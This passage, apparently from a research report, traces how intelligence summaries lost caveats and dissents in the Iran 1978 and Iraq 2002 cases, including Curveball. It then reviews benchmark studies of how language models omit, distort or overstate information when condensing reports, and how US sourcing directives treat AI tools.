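They found that analysts spent most of their effort on current events. Analysts would write a short item about the latest riot or strike, and perhaps the government's response, then update the story in the next day's item. This was useful to a busy official, but the format gave analysts little reason to ask whether the events of the past six months had changed the overall picture. A reader could have followed the crisis every morning without learning that the regime might collapse.

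The analysts also rarely re-examined their assumption that the Shah would survive. They thought he was strong, had a loyal army and would use force if the unrest became dangerous enough. Jervis saw that this belief was almost impossible to disprove before the Shah fell, because analysts could take his restraint as a sign that the danger was not yet serious.

A declassified CIA memo on the Iran estimates suggests that longer papers did not test the assumption either. The estimates considered what would happen if the Shah died, naturally or by assassination, and until November 1978 their conclusion was that the Crown Prince, the Empress, the elite and the military would hold the monarchy together. The memo also mentions a paper that the interagency board for approving estimates never considered. The CIA formally abandoned that paper on 1 February 1979, the day Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the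 revolution's leader, returned to Tehran.

Part of the problem began before anyone in Washington condensed the reports. In *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution*, Connelly, Hicks, Jervis and colleagues (2021) used computers to analyse diplomatic documents in bulk, including their volume and emotional tone. They found that officials in Iran reported the protests but did not at first stress how severe the situation was, so even a perfect summary of those cables would have understated it.

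Leaders might not have listened to a sharper warning. The National Security Archive describes a persistently optimistic view in Washington that the Shah could manage on his own, at a time when arms talks with the Soviet Union and peace in the Middle East took priority. Joint estimates can also obscure disagreement. In *Crisis and Intelligence*, a study of two crises, Kitchens observes that agencies writing an estimate together tend to settle real differences by consensus, sometimes until the result is ambiguous. The main fault that Devlin and Jervis identified would be hard to find by comparing a daily item with the reports behind it, because the item could be accurate and still rest on an unwritten assumption.

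### Iraq, 2002: one claim in four documents

The Iraq case best shows a single claim passing through several documents. In September 2002, as Congress debated military action, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Such estimates give the joint judgment of all the US intelligence agencies and typically take three to six months. This one took about three weeks, with one all-day meeting to settle the text, and its drafters began by borrowing language from earlier papers.

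This section traces the claim that Iraq was "reconstituting", or rebuilding, its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors concluded after the war that Iraq had not tried to do so since 1991. The claim's wording and the dissents come mostly from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The account of the briefs comes from *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of the report by a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

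| Document | The nuclear claim | The dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Full estimate, 1 October 2002 | Most agencies think Iraq is rebuilding its programme; moderate confidence | The State Department's intelligence bureau disagrees; the Energy Department disputes a main piece of evidence |
| Key judgments of the estimate | "In the view of most agencies", Iraq is rebuilding | Both still appear; State's view is at the end |
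| Public White Paper, 4 October 2002 | "Most analysts assess" that Iraq is rebuilding | State's alternative view is gone; "some" specialists doubt the evidence |
| President's daily briefs, before and after the estimate | Text still classified; the commission found that they overstated the case | Short articles and headlines left little room for doubt |

In the full estimate, the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research did not see a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing an "integrated and comprehensive approach to acquire nuclear weapons". The other three agencies that analyse all types of intelligence, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Energy Department, backed the claim.

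The agencies were more divided over the main evidence, Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. The Energy Department, which had the government's nuclear experts, thought they probably were not, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The estimate attributed the centrifuge theory to "most agencies", which was true only because the count included NSA and the imagery agency, which collect intelligence but do not analyse all of it. Readers had to know what each agency does to see that the analysts were evenly split.

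The key judgments, the estimate's short list of conclusions, included the nuclear dissents but presented some other claims less carefully. One stated flatly that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA biological weapons analyst told the committee that the main text was more cautious and that "we assess" should have come before those words. A State Department analyst regretted that the agencies had not coordinated the key judgments properly, because many people read nothing else. The estimate was 90 pages long, almost twice the usual length, which may have discouraged officials from reading further while giving them the impression that it contained plenty of evidence.

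Three days later the director of central intelligence published an unclassified version, the White Paper, for Congress and the public. Its key judgments were nearly identical in layout and substance, but they no longer referred readers to the State Department's alternative view. The passage on the tubes now included the words "All intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons". "Most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while "some" thought they were for conventional weapons. The passage did not identify the Energy Department as one of the doubters.

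Officials told the committee they left out the names because Iraq could use the rocket explanation as a cover story if it learned that an American agency believed it. This concern is reasonable, but the public still got a false idea of who disagreed and how much they knew about centrifuges, which shows that condensing can mislead even when an editor has good grounds for each cut.

Elsewhere in the White Paper, the editors removed "we judge" and "we assess", which turned several assessments into statements of fact. The Los Angeles Times reported the change in July 2004 in *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The official in charge told the committee that the reason was stylistic. He did not know whether the paper would name an author, so readers might wonder who "we" were. He also thought the heading "key judgments" showed that everything under it was a judgment. But a 1998 White Paper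 on Iraq had conveyed doubt almost entirely without "we", using words such as "probably" and "apparently".

The White Paper changed the estimate's substance as well as its style. In the estimate, the agencies acknowledged having "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile before giving a range of 100 to 500 metric tons. The White Paper gave "a few hundred" tons without that caveat. It also omitted a footnote in which the Air Force's intelligence chief argued that Iraq's small drones were mainly for reconnaissance. The editors added a phrase about possible biological attacks on the American homeland. The estimate had discussed such attacks separately, and mainly as something Iraq might attempt if its government feared for its survival.

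**The daily briefs.** The briefs are the last stage and the hardest to examine because they remain secret. The White House refused to show them to the Senate committee, but the Silberman-Robb commission saw the relevant articles, so this account relies on its description. The commission found that the articles were too short to express much doubt and that their headlines expressed none. It also found that frequent reports on one subject looked like confirmation even when they all came from the same source. This is circular reporting, in which one source's claim arrives by several routes and readers count it as several sources.

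The commission also noticed that briefs could lead to more briefs. When a senior official asked a follow-up question, the answer went out as another brief to other readers as well, so one person's curiosity about Iraq could make the subject look more important to everyone else. Because the briefs had begun long before October 2002, some officials probably came to the estimate already convinced and read its cautious passages as more confident than intended.

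The commissioners called the daily reports "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the estimate, in a passage the White House (2005) later quoted. The White House put more weight on their statement that the underlying intelligence was not "markedly different" from what Congress had received. Both statements can be true, because two documents can contain much the same information and still leave readers with very different levels of certainty.

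### What the Iraq inquiries blamed

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that most of the major key judgments either overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it. It blamed poor tradecraft and a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and said that omitting caveats from the White Paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. It found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions on weapons. But its 2004 report covers only part of how the claims reached the public, because the committee left for a later phase the question of whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence.

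The Silberman-Robb commission also found no political pressure. It blamed weak collection, inadequate checks on sources, and analysis dominated by assumptions. Nearly all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants, for example, came from one fabricator, code-named Curveball. The commission also faulted format and repetition, mainly in the daily briefs.

The tubes show how the assumption worked. They had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Most agencies discounted this match because the tubes *could* have gone into centrifuges, and they dismissed Iraq's own explanation as a cover story, so they treated evidence for rockets as evidence of deception. As with the belief that the Shah would eventually use force, almost no report could have disproved the theory.

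### Would a better process have changed the judgment?

Jervis, who later studied the Iraq failure as well, argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have changed their conclusion. Given Iraq's history of building weapons and hiding them, active programmes were the most plausible explanation of what the agencies knew.

Analysts complained to the Senate committee about the rush to produce the estimate, but many thought their main conclusions would have been the same with more time, and the committee agreed that the deadline had not caused the basic errors. The vice chairman of the council that produced the estimate said outside reviewers would have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. The Silberman-Robb commission accepted that the original hypothesis was reasonable. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers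 knew about some of his decisions to stop work and destroy stocks, and doubts would have remained even if the CIA had recruited one of them.

Jervis's argument is stronger on chemical and biological weapons than on the nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau was not persuaded by much the same evidence of a nuclear programme, and the government's own experts rejected the centrifuge theory. A better process might at least have given those objections more weight. The commission thought the agencies could have been "less wrong" and, above all, more candid about what they did not know.

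A less certain assessment could also have mattered even if its conclusion had stayed the same. "Baghdad has chemical weapons" gives stronger grounds for war than "we think so, but have little specific information." It is impossible to know whether the president or Congress would have acted differently on the second version. Later reforms, including the analytic standards in Directive 203, aimed partly to make analysts state their uncertainty.

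### A human baseline for machine summaries

These cases make it unfair to compare a model's summary with a perfect one. Caballero and Jenkins (2024), of the US Air Force Institute of Technology, want researchers to measure the errors that arise as information moves through defence organisations and compare a model's fabrications with them. In *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, they describe these organisations as large bureaucracies in which many offices exist to gather information, condense it and send it to the next level up. Information can go wrong at each handover, a process they call "transmission chaining". They also suggest testing how well people and models summarise the same data and how the results affect decisions.

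Caballero and Jenkins proposed this for future studies and reported no results. They are fairly optimistic about machine summaries, which they expect to speed up slow staff work, but a human baseline would be just as useful to a sceptic. The 4% fabrication rate that Palmieri and colleagues found in their review is hard to interpret without a human rate to compare it with. If human staff introduce unsupported claims into 1% of their summaries, 4% is alarming, but if they do so in 10%, the machine does better on that measure.

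Fabrications alone would be too narrow a measure. "Khoai had met the enemy" would count as one if a model had written it, since the source did not support it. But NSA could have reproduced all six intercepts in its chronology perfectly and still misled readers by leaving out the other 53. A fair test would therefore need separate scores for:

- statements that the sources do not support;
- important contrary evidence that the summary leaves out;
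- caveats and dissents that disappear or become vaguer;
- single sources that look like several.

Even these scores would not reveal the main fault in the Iran reporting. A faithful summary repeats the mistakes in its source, so an accurate digest of the Iraq estimate would have included the mistaken judgement that Iraq was probably rebuilding its nuclear programme. Testers would need to judge separately whether a summary matched its sources and whether it helped readers notice a weak assumption.

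In a practical version of the test, analysts and a model would condense the same reports to the same length, and graders who had read the originals would mark the summaries without knowing who wrote them. The analysts should face a realistic deadline, because NSA's crisis staff were working shifts of twelve to sixteen hours in August 1964. The test should also run through several rounds, with each summary condensed further in the next, because a single round would miss gradual changes like those between the Iraq estimate and the documents based on it.

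Declassified files could supply the reports, but the best-known cases would make poor tests. A current model has probably learned from its training data that the second Tonkin attack never happened and that Iraq had no nuclear programme. Testers would need obscure cases, or invented ones with realistic reports.

Famous failures also can't establish the human error rate, because governments order inquiries after disasters, not after ordinary summaries that served their readers well. Adding Israel's intelligence failures of 1973 and 2023 would give researchers more examples of what can go wrong but wouldn't show how often it does. Measuring that would require a random sample of routine summaries and the reports they condensed.

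An average error rate could also hide an important difference between people and machines. The State Department's analysts reached their own view of Iraq's nuclear programme because they worked separately from the CIA's. If both agencies had used the same model to condense the evidence, the same omission could have misled both. A service could therefore reduce the number of errors in each summary and still become less able to catch them. So researchers should also test whether several agencies using one model make the same mistakes more often than separate teams of analysts do.

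## What does a language model drop, change or add when it condenses reports?

No public study appears to have compared how people and models condense the same intelligence reports, a comparison Caballero and Jenkins proposed. Researchers have run similar comparisons on court files, medical notes, news and scientific papers. In the broadest recent test, people still wrote more informative and faithful summaries, while the best models wrote smoother ones.

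*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The texts included Chinese fiction, sets of news articles and EU law. Annotators ranked one human summary and five model summaries of each text without knowing who wrote them. They ranked the human summary above any given model's 66% to 90% of the time. On a five-point scale, the human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT and Claude led by 0.13 to 0.25 points on coherence.

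Several earlier studies, from 2023 and 2024, found that models summarized as well as people or better. Liu and colleagues think this is partly because those studies asked readers which summary they preferred overall, so fluency could make up for missing content. But the gaps they found between human and model summaries are modest, and the human summaries came from published collections, some written by experts. A duty officer at the end of a twelve-hour shift might not summarize as well.

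On popular science, the study's human summaries scored below the models' average when checkers accepted only claims found in the source document. Their scores recovered when checkers also accepted outside knowledge, because the human writers had added true background. The stricter rule is the right one for intelligence summaries, where even a true addition can't be traced to a source if no report supports it, so this result favours the models more in intelligence work than it did in the study.

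### Six reports on a missile test

Suppose an intelligence service wants to know whether a state is about to test a missile. It has six reports, all fictional:

1. 3 March: an agent tells a handler that a test is likely within two weeks if the fuel arrives on time.
2. 4 March: another agency reports the same agent's account under a different code name.
3. 5 March: an embassy sends home the same account, which a diplomat heard from a contact of the agent.
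4. 6 March: a satellite image shows no missile on the launch pad, but cloud covers half of the pad.
5. 8 March: in an intercepted call, an officer at the site cancels a fuel delivery.
6. 9 March: a partner service notes that the activity at the site is probably routine maintenance.

All the evidence for a test comes from one person, who attached a condition that may since have failed. A fluent four-line summary could hide this almost completely:

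| Line of the summary | What it lost or changed |
|---|---|
| "Multiple sources report that a missile test will take place within two weeks." | One agent became several sources, and "likely" became "will". The condition about fuel is missing, and so is the date from which the two weeks run. |
| "Satellite imagery shows that the launch pad is currently empty." | The cloud is missing, and an image from 6 March now describes the present. |
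| "A partner service has observed maintenance at the site, consistent with launch preparations." | "Probably routine" is missing. No report connects the maintenance with a launch. |
| "Overall, the reporting indicates that a test is imminent." | The cancelled fuel delivery appears nowhere, and neither does the conflict between the reports. |

This summary is fictional too. A good current model might avoid all of these faults on six short reports. But each type of fault has turned up in tests on real documents, which were often much longer.

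### Fabrication

The phrase "consistent with launch preparations" is the summary's one clear fabrication. Activity at a launch site probably often came before a launch in the model's training data, so the phrase is a natural continuation of the sentence.

Blatant errors have become uncommon when the task is easy. *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of scientific papers, found that fewer than 0.4% of very short summaries contradicted longer summaries of the same paper. The models summarized one paper at a time, so they had no conflicting accounts to reconcile.

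Errors are more common where the writer has to combine information. Liu and colleagues checked individual claims with four automated methods, and human summaries scored as more reliable than model summaries on all four, particularly for claims that required reasoning or synthesis. *Sci2Pol* (2025) tested models on turning research papers into briefs for policymakers, which is closer to an analyst's job. Strong models often added outside context and speculative recommendations that went beyond the study. When the same benchmark had models check claims against a paper, they often rated overstated claims as fully supported. An intelligence service that uses one model to check another's summary could therefore miss such overstatements.

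### Omissions from long files

Models now leave out more than they make up, at least on long files. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) gave 12 models the documents from 100 American civil rights cases, most of them filed in 2025. The largest files ran to about 512,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), or several novels' worth of text. The researchers compared each model's summary with a legal expert's, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the parties and the terms of any settlement.

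The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 55% of the checklist details in the experts' summaries. Of the details it included, 67% matched the experts'. Some of the other third may also be true, because the scoring penalized true details that the expert had left out. For ten of the 12 models, the second percentage was at least ten points higher than the first. All 12 date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably score higher.

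The models handled simple facts well and rare ones badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always got the filing date right, but scored 0.12 or less out of 1 on each of the three settlement items. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, which usually appeared near the end of the documents. A likely explanation is that the parties' names recur throughout the documents and so have many chances to influence the summary, whereas a settlement clause may have only one. The test can't separate the effect of rarity from that of position. Either effect would make a model more likely to mishandle report 5, a single intercept that could be near the end of a file of several hundred reports.

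Most models did worse on longer files. Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score fell by about 10% between the shortest files and the longest. GPT-5's score held steady but was lower overall. Some omissions occurred because the models wrote shorter summaries. On the longer files, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800.

Dou and colleagues partly remedied this by having models work through the files a piece at a time and update a checklist after each piece. The models recovered 28 percentage points more of the experts' details this way than the top models' summaries had. But early errors tended to stay on the list, so the method traded some accuracy for better coverage.

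The order of the reports may also matter. Liu and colleagues found that models follow the order of their source more closely than human writers, who rearrange material to suit an argument. If software supplies the six missile reports by date, the first three all give the agent's account.

*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and other models on three sets of fictional field reports that are popular for training intelligence analysts. The largest set had 111 reports, 46 of them irrelevant. The models tended to summarise what the reports stated and miss the hidden plot that connected them. Those models are far behind current ones, so the study is now mainly useful as a design for a new test with fresh exercises.

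### Lost hedges and over-broad claims

Doctors write "possible" or "cannot exclude", as analysts write "likely", to tell the next reader how strong the evidence is. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, identified 9,184 expressions of certainty or doubt in 1,200 clinical documents and had three models summarise the documents for a clinician taking over the patient's care. When a summary kept a finding, it kept the original level of certainty only 43–46% of the time. In 38–42% of cases, it dropped the qualifying words and stated the finding as fact. The summaries made findings less certain only about 2% of the time, so the errors did not cancel out.

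The exact percentages are uncertain. Software picked out the expressions, and a human check found it about 82% accurate. Also, about a third of the expressions were plain denials such as "no evidence of" rather than hedges. The study tested small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b), and larger models may do better. But small models are cheap, so an agency with a hundred thousand reports to condense would be tempted to use them.

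The models lost hedges even though they could recognise them. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted 78% of the expressions into the right one of five levels. Du and colleagues suggest that preserving doubt becomes a lower priority when a model has to produce short, fluent text. The audience also mattered. When the models rewrote the documents in plain language for patients, they preserved the level of certainty only 34–39% of the time. A digest for a minister might likewise lose more hedges than one for a fellow analyst.

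Language models may be especially likely to drop doubt when it is expressed in casual speech. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which used Japanese YouTube videos, found that summarising removed conversational hedges but left formal ones relatively prominent. A summary of a debriefing could therefore make an agent who said "I suppose so, maybe" sound surer than one who said "probably".

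The largest study of over-broad claims is a little older. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three changes:

- A result about particular patients becomes a statement about patients in general.
- A past-tense result becomes a present-tense one.
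- A description becomes a recommendation.

Across all ten models, the odds that a summary contained such a broad conclusion were about twice those for the original abstract, but the models differed widely. When DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B summarized 100 medical abstracts, the share of texts with broad conclusions rose by 26 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model and the instructions. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Newer models mostly did worse than older ones, so an agency can't assume that an upgrade will fix the problem.

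Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with experts who had written short digests of 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' digests were not significantly broader than the articles. Summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion that the experts' digests had. This is good evidence that those three chatbots did worse than specialists writing for other specialists, but it doesn't show that people generally do better than models. The comparison included no Claude model.

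The cause is uncertain. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during a model's training may reward confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated unqualified generalisations more highly than either laypeople or scientists did, which may be another cause.

Asking for accuracy can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Du and colleagues' more specific instruction, which included keeping uncertain statements uncertain, raised the share of findings with the right level of certainty to 56–63%. The two studies used different models and texts, so they are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that it helps to tell the model exactly what to preserve. Even so, about a quarter of the findings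 in Du and colleagues' summaries became plain assertions.

### Altered probability words

A summary can also keep a hedge but change its strength. Du and colleagues found that when models had no special instructions, they moved findings towards certainty, without making them definite, in 5–6% of cases. This is much rarer than dropping the hedge, but harder to spot because the sentence still looks cautious.

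*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to assign a probability to each of eleven expressions, such as "possible", and compared the answers with the combined results of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the right order and placed "even chance" where people do, but they gave most of the others higher probabilities than people did. The gap was widest for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

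Suppose a foreign service writes that a test is "possible", and an agency has a model convert this into the agency's official terms. If the model treats the word as meaning 51%, it might choose "roughly even chance", a stronger claim than many human writers would intend. People also disagree about "possible", with some putting it near zero and others near 50%, so the original word was already unclear. Petridis and colleagues tested words outside of reports and did not measure how often models make such substitutions in summaries.

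Context could make the distortion worse. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and others, which found that models assign a higher probability to the same uncertainty word when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. People do this too, but much less. If a model's training data contained many missile tests by a particular state, the model might take "possible" to mean a higher probability in a report about that state than in one about its neighbour.

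### Missing dates and conditions

Some of the changes of tense that Peters and Chin-Yee describe are harmless in medicine. If drinking coffee *did not* cause extra heartbeats in a trial, few readers will object to a summary that says it *does not*. The same change matters more in intelligence, because a launch pad that was empty on 6 March may have a missile on it by the 10th.

Dropped conditions matter in both fields. In one example, the original reported that a diabetes drug, at two specific weekly doses, had controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The agent's "if the fuel arrives on time" is a similar condition. It looks minor until report 5 arrives, when it becomes the most important part of the agent's account.

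*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is the largest test of how AI handles current events. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, largely because of Gemini, and 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy.

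Many of the errors involved time. Assistants named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. In another answer, Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial as "underway" based on a BBC article from 2006. Finland's broadcaster, Yle, noticed that assistants combined articles from different dates into a single misleading story. The question about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which had kept changing, was among those that gave assistants the most trouble. This weakness matters for intelligence because counts in crisis reporting often change daily.

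Of the answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them, including altered wording and quotes that appeared in no source.

The 45% figure is not an error rate for intelligence summaries. The assistants had to find their own articles, so the figure combines search and writing failures, whereas an analyst often gives a model a fixed set of reports. The broadcasters also have a commercial and reputational interest in how AI companies use their work. The products were improving quickly, too. In the BBC's comparison, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the two rounds differed somewhat in method and product versions. Current assistants may well do better still.

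### Conflicting reports and repeated ones

A summary usually reads best when it tells a single story, which is a problem when the reports disagree. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of differing accounts of history, found that ordinary model summaries presented a consensus that did not exist. If one source gives 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, an average of the two represents neither. Models preserved the conflict and attributed each claim better when explicitly instructed to.

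When sources conflict, models may also report only one side. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed contradictory statements in collections of text and asked models a question about them. Even when the text was only about 1,000 words long, almost every reply gave one answer without mentioning the other. The researchers had asked for just a name, which left little room to point out a contradiction. When they removed that restriction, the models reported more of the conflicts but still missed a large majority. The study tested question answering rather than summarising, but an analyst who asks a chatbot "Is the pad empty?" is using it in much the same way.

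Circular reporting creates the opposite illusion, that separate sources agree, and this can greatly change a judgment. Suppose an analyst starts by giving a missile test a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and the agent is three times as likely to report preparations if a test is coming as if it isn't. One report triples the odds to 3 to 4, a 43% chance. Three independent reports of the same quality would multiply the original odds by 27, to 27 to 4, or 87%. Anyone who treats reports 1, 2 and 3 as independent therefore roughly doubles the estimate without any new evidence.

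Several recent papers suggest that models make this mistake. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports that duplicated news stories can lead models to misjudge whether claims are true. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models gave too much weight to several publications from one clinical trial. Models that recognised the shared trial did not always allow for it when weighing the evidence. The paper also cites Naphade's finding that paraphrased repetition can influence models more than separate supporting documents do. Reports 1, 2 and 3 are paraphrases of this kind.

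Reports can also overlap only partly. If the second agency had questioned the agent again, report 2 might have contained something new, and a summary that ignored the report would have lost that information. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) sets up test cases with four degrees of dependence between reports. Each case has an exact correct answer, so researchers can measure whether a model gives too much weight to a repeated source.

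A better model can't solve the whole problem, because reports 2 and 3 may contain nothing to show that they come from the same agent. In that case, a human analyst with only the text couldn't tell either. Someone with access to the source's identity has to record the connection before the reports are condensed.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

Omissions are harder to catch than fabrications, because a fabrication appears in the summary and can be checked against its source. An analyst who doubts that the maintenance is "consistent with launch preparations" can look up report 6 and find something different there, though busy readers may not do this. To discover that the summary left out the fuel cancellation, the analyst would have to read all the reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

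A reviewer can check a four-line summary for fabrications with at most a few searches, however large the file behind it, but checking for omissions takes longer with every report in the file. The legal experts whose summaries Dou and colleagues used spent between one and four hours on each, and a reviewer would need about as long to be confident that nothing important was missing.

Omissions can also make a summary more convincing. Report 5 conflicts with the agent's account, so without it the four lines fit together better and a reader has less reason to be suspicious.

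Like the reader, many automated checks miss facts that the summary leaves out, because they check only whether each claim in the summary has support. Measures of overall similarity are no better at catching small but important losses. Du and colleagues calculated one common measure for their clinical texts and got scores of around 82% in every condition, even though the models had turned many tentative findings into definite ones.

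A checklist helps because the checker knows what to look for. Dou and colleagues built a tool that searches the original documents for each item on a list, and it needed far less computing than having a model read everything. But the best method they tried for filling in the checklist from the case documents scored only 47 out of 100, compared with 72 when working from a finished summary. People also can't list everything in advance. In the legal test, 78% of the experts' summaries included facts that were not on the checklist, about seven per summary. A checklist for missile tests would probably include fuel deliveries, so a checker using it would notice the missing intercept, but it would not help with a type of evidence that nobody had thought to list.

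## Can a reader trace a summary's claims back to their sources?

An analyst who doubts a line in a summary can check the report it came from if the summary cites a report, the citation is correct and the analyst has permission to read it. American agencies have had rules on citing sources since 2007, but ODNI wrote them for human authors.

### Directive 206

The current version of Intelligence Community Directive 206 dates from January 2015, according to FAS. Its text, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets out three main ways to tell readers about sources:

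- A source reference citation is a numbered endnote. Analysts add one whenever they cite a source in the text, or when a judgment, an alternative view or a level of confidence depends on one. The note gives the originator, the date and an identifier for retrieving the document. It should point to the most original source that is suitable for use.
- A source descriptor is a short account of how good a single source is. It can cover the source's access, reliability and motives, among other factors.
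- A source summary statement assesses the sources as a group. It covers their strengths and weaknesses, which of them matter most to the key judgments, and where they support or contradict each other. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them.

In the invented missile case, a citation would lead the reader to the agent's report of 3 March. The reader would learn from a descriptor whether the agent works at the launch site or has a cousin who does, whether the agent's earlier reports proved right, and whether the service pays for each report. A source summary statement could correct the worst fault in the four-line summary by making clear that the case for a test rests on one agent, whose account arrived by three routes, and that an intercept is evidence against a test.

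Analysts must take the descriptor for an intelligence source from the original document, and they must flag and explain any substantial change to it. They can easily break this rule when they use a language model, because it paraphrases unless told not to. If the model changes "untested, with indirect access" to "a source close to the programme", the reader gets a different impression of the source and no sign that the descriptor has changed.

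The directive covers only product types that agencies have put on a central list, and it defines a product as something an agency has reviewed and sent to outside readers. A machine summary that an analyst reads at their desk is therefore exempt, although the assessment the analyst builds on it may not be. If the assessment is covered, the analyst has to cite the original reports in it. But an analyst who has read only the summary can copy its endnotes, and the citations will look the same as those of an analyst who opened every report.

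In an emergency, an agency can also send a product without full sourcing if there is no time to include it, and reissue a complete version within 30 days. A leader may act on the first version before the complete one arrives.

### Citing open sources and AI tools

In December 2024 ODNI issued Standard 206-01, which applies the directive to open and commercial sources. It replaced a 2017 standard that was not public, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research explains in a guide for open-source investigators that the standard separates publicly available information, such as a news article, from commercially available information, such as a purchased satellite image.

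Much of this material reaches analysts through companies that collect and resell it. If the provider did not create the data, the citation should identify who did, where the data is hosted, and any changes or additions. Analysts must also keep, for at least a year, a record of any fast-changing source that shaped their conclusions.

The standard includes ODNI's first rules for citing AI. Analysts must treat an AI tool much like a source and give readers enough detail to judge it. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a checklist for practitioners, lists the tool's name and version, its measured performance, the origin of its training data and its settings.

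Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, an article for a software vendor, reproduces ODNI's sample descriptor for generative AI. The descriptor contains the name of an invented platform and the full prompt, which asks for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader can see from this that the analyst asked for citations, but not whether the tool supplied real ones or whether anyone opened them. Rerunning the prompt may not reproduce the report either, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

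The rule on resold data is a better guide for machine summaries. A model that condenses ten news articles is closer to a data reseller than to an original source, so an analyst who uses its summary ought to cite the articles and not just the model. MeriTalk reports that, under the standard, agencies should also minimise the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data, which could reasonably include a summary of articles whose reliability nobody has assessed.

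These AI rules cover open and commercial material. When a model summarizes agents' reports or intercepts, the older directive applies, and it does not mention AI. Yet access and motive matter most with human agents, as the Iraq war source known as Curveball showed.

### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Silberman-Robb commission reconstructed the case in 2005. A foreign intelligence service questioned him but would not let American officers do so, saying he refused to speak to Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* identifies the service as Germany's BND. The BND passed the results to the human intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

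Nobody on the American side established whether he was telling the truth. The Defense Intelligence Agency's branch saw itself as a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts. The analysts found his account consistent and technically plausible, but they could not tell from the reports whether he had ever been where he claimed.

Official statements became more certain as the reports accumulated. In December 2000 an intelligence report attributed the claim that Iraq had mobile production of biological agents to a single source and cautioned that the agencies could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA weapons analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents. In September 2002 the director of central intelligence told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production. The Iraq estimate that October attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources".

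| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What became of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA concluded in 2004 that he had invented his account |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | Took back the claim in October 2003 |
| A source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a fabrication notice in May 2002, before the estimate |
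| A fourth source | 1 | Also proved problematic |

The word "multiple" was literally true, but a reader could not tell that nearly everything came from one man. The estimate also described Curveball as "deemed credible". The agencies apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would take the phrase to mean that they thought he was honest.

The CIA received several warnings before the war:

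- In May 2000 an American official met him to look for medical evidence of a biological accident he claimed to have witnessed. The tests were inconclusive. The official noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the BND had said he spoke none.
- In early 2001 the BND reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him.
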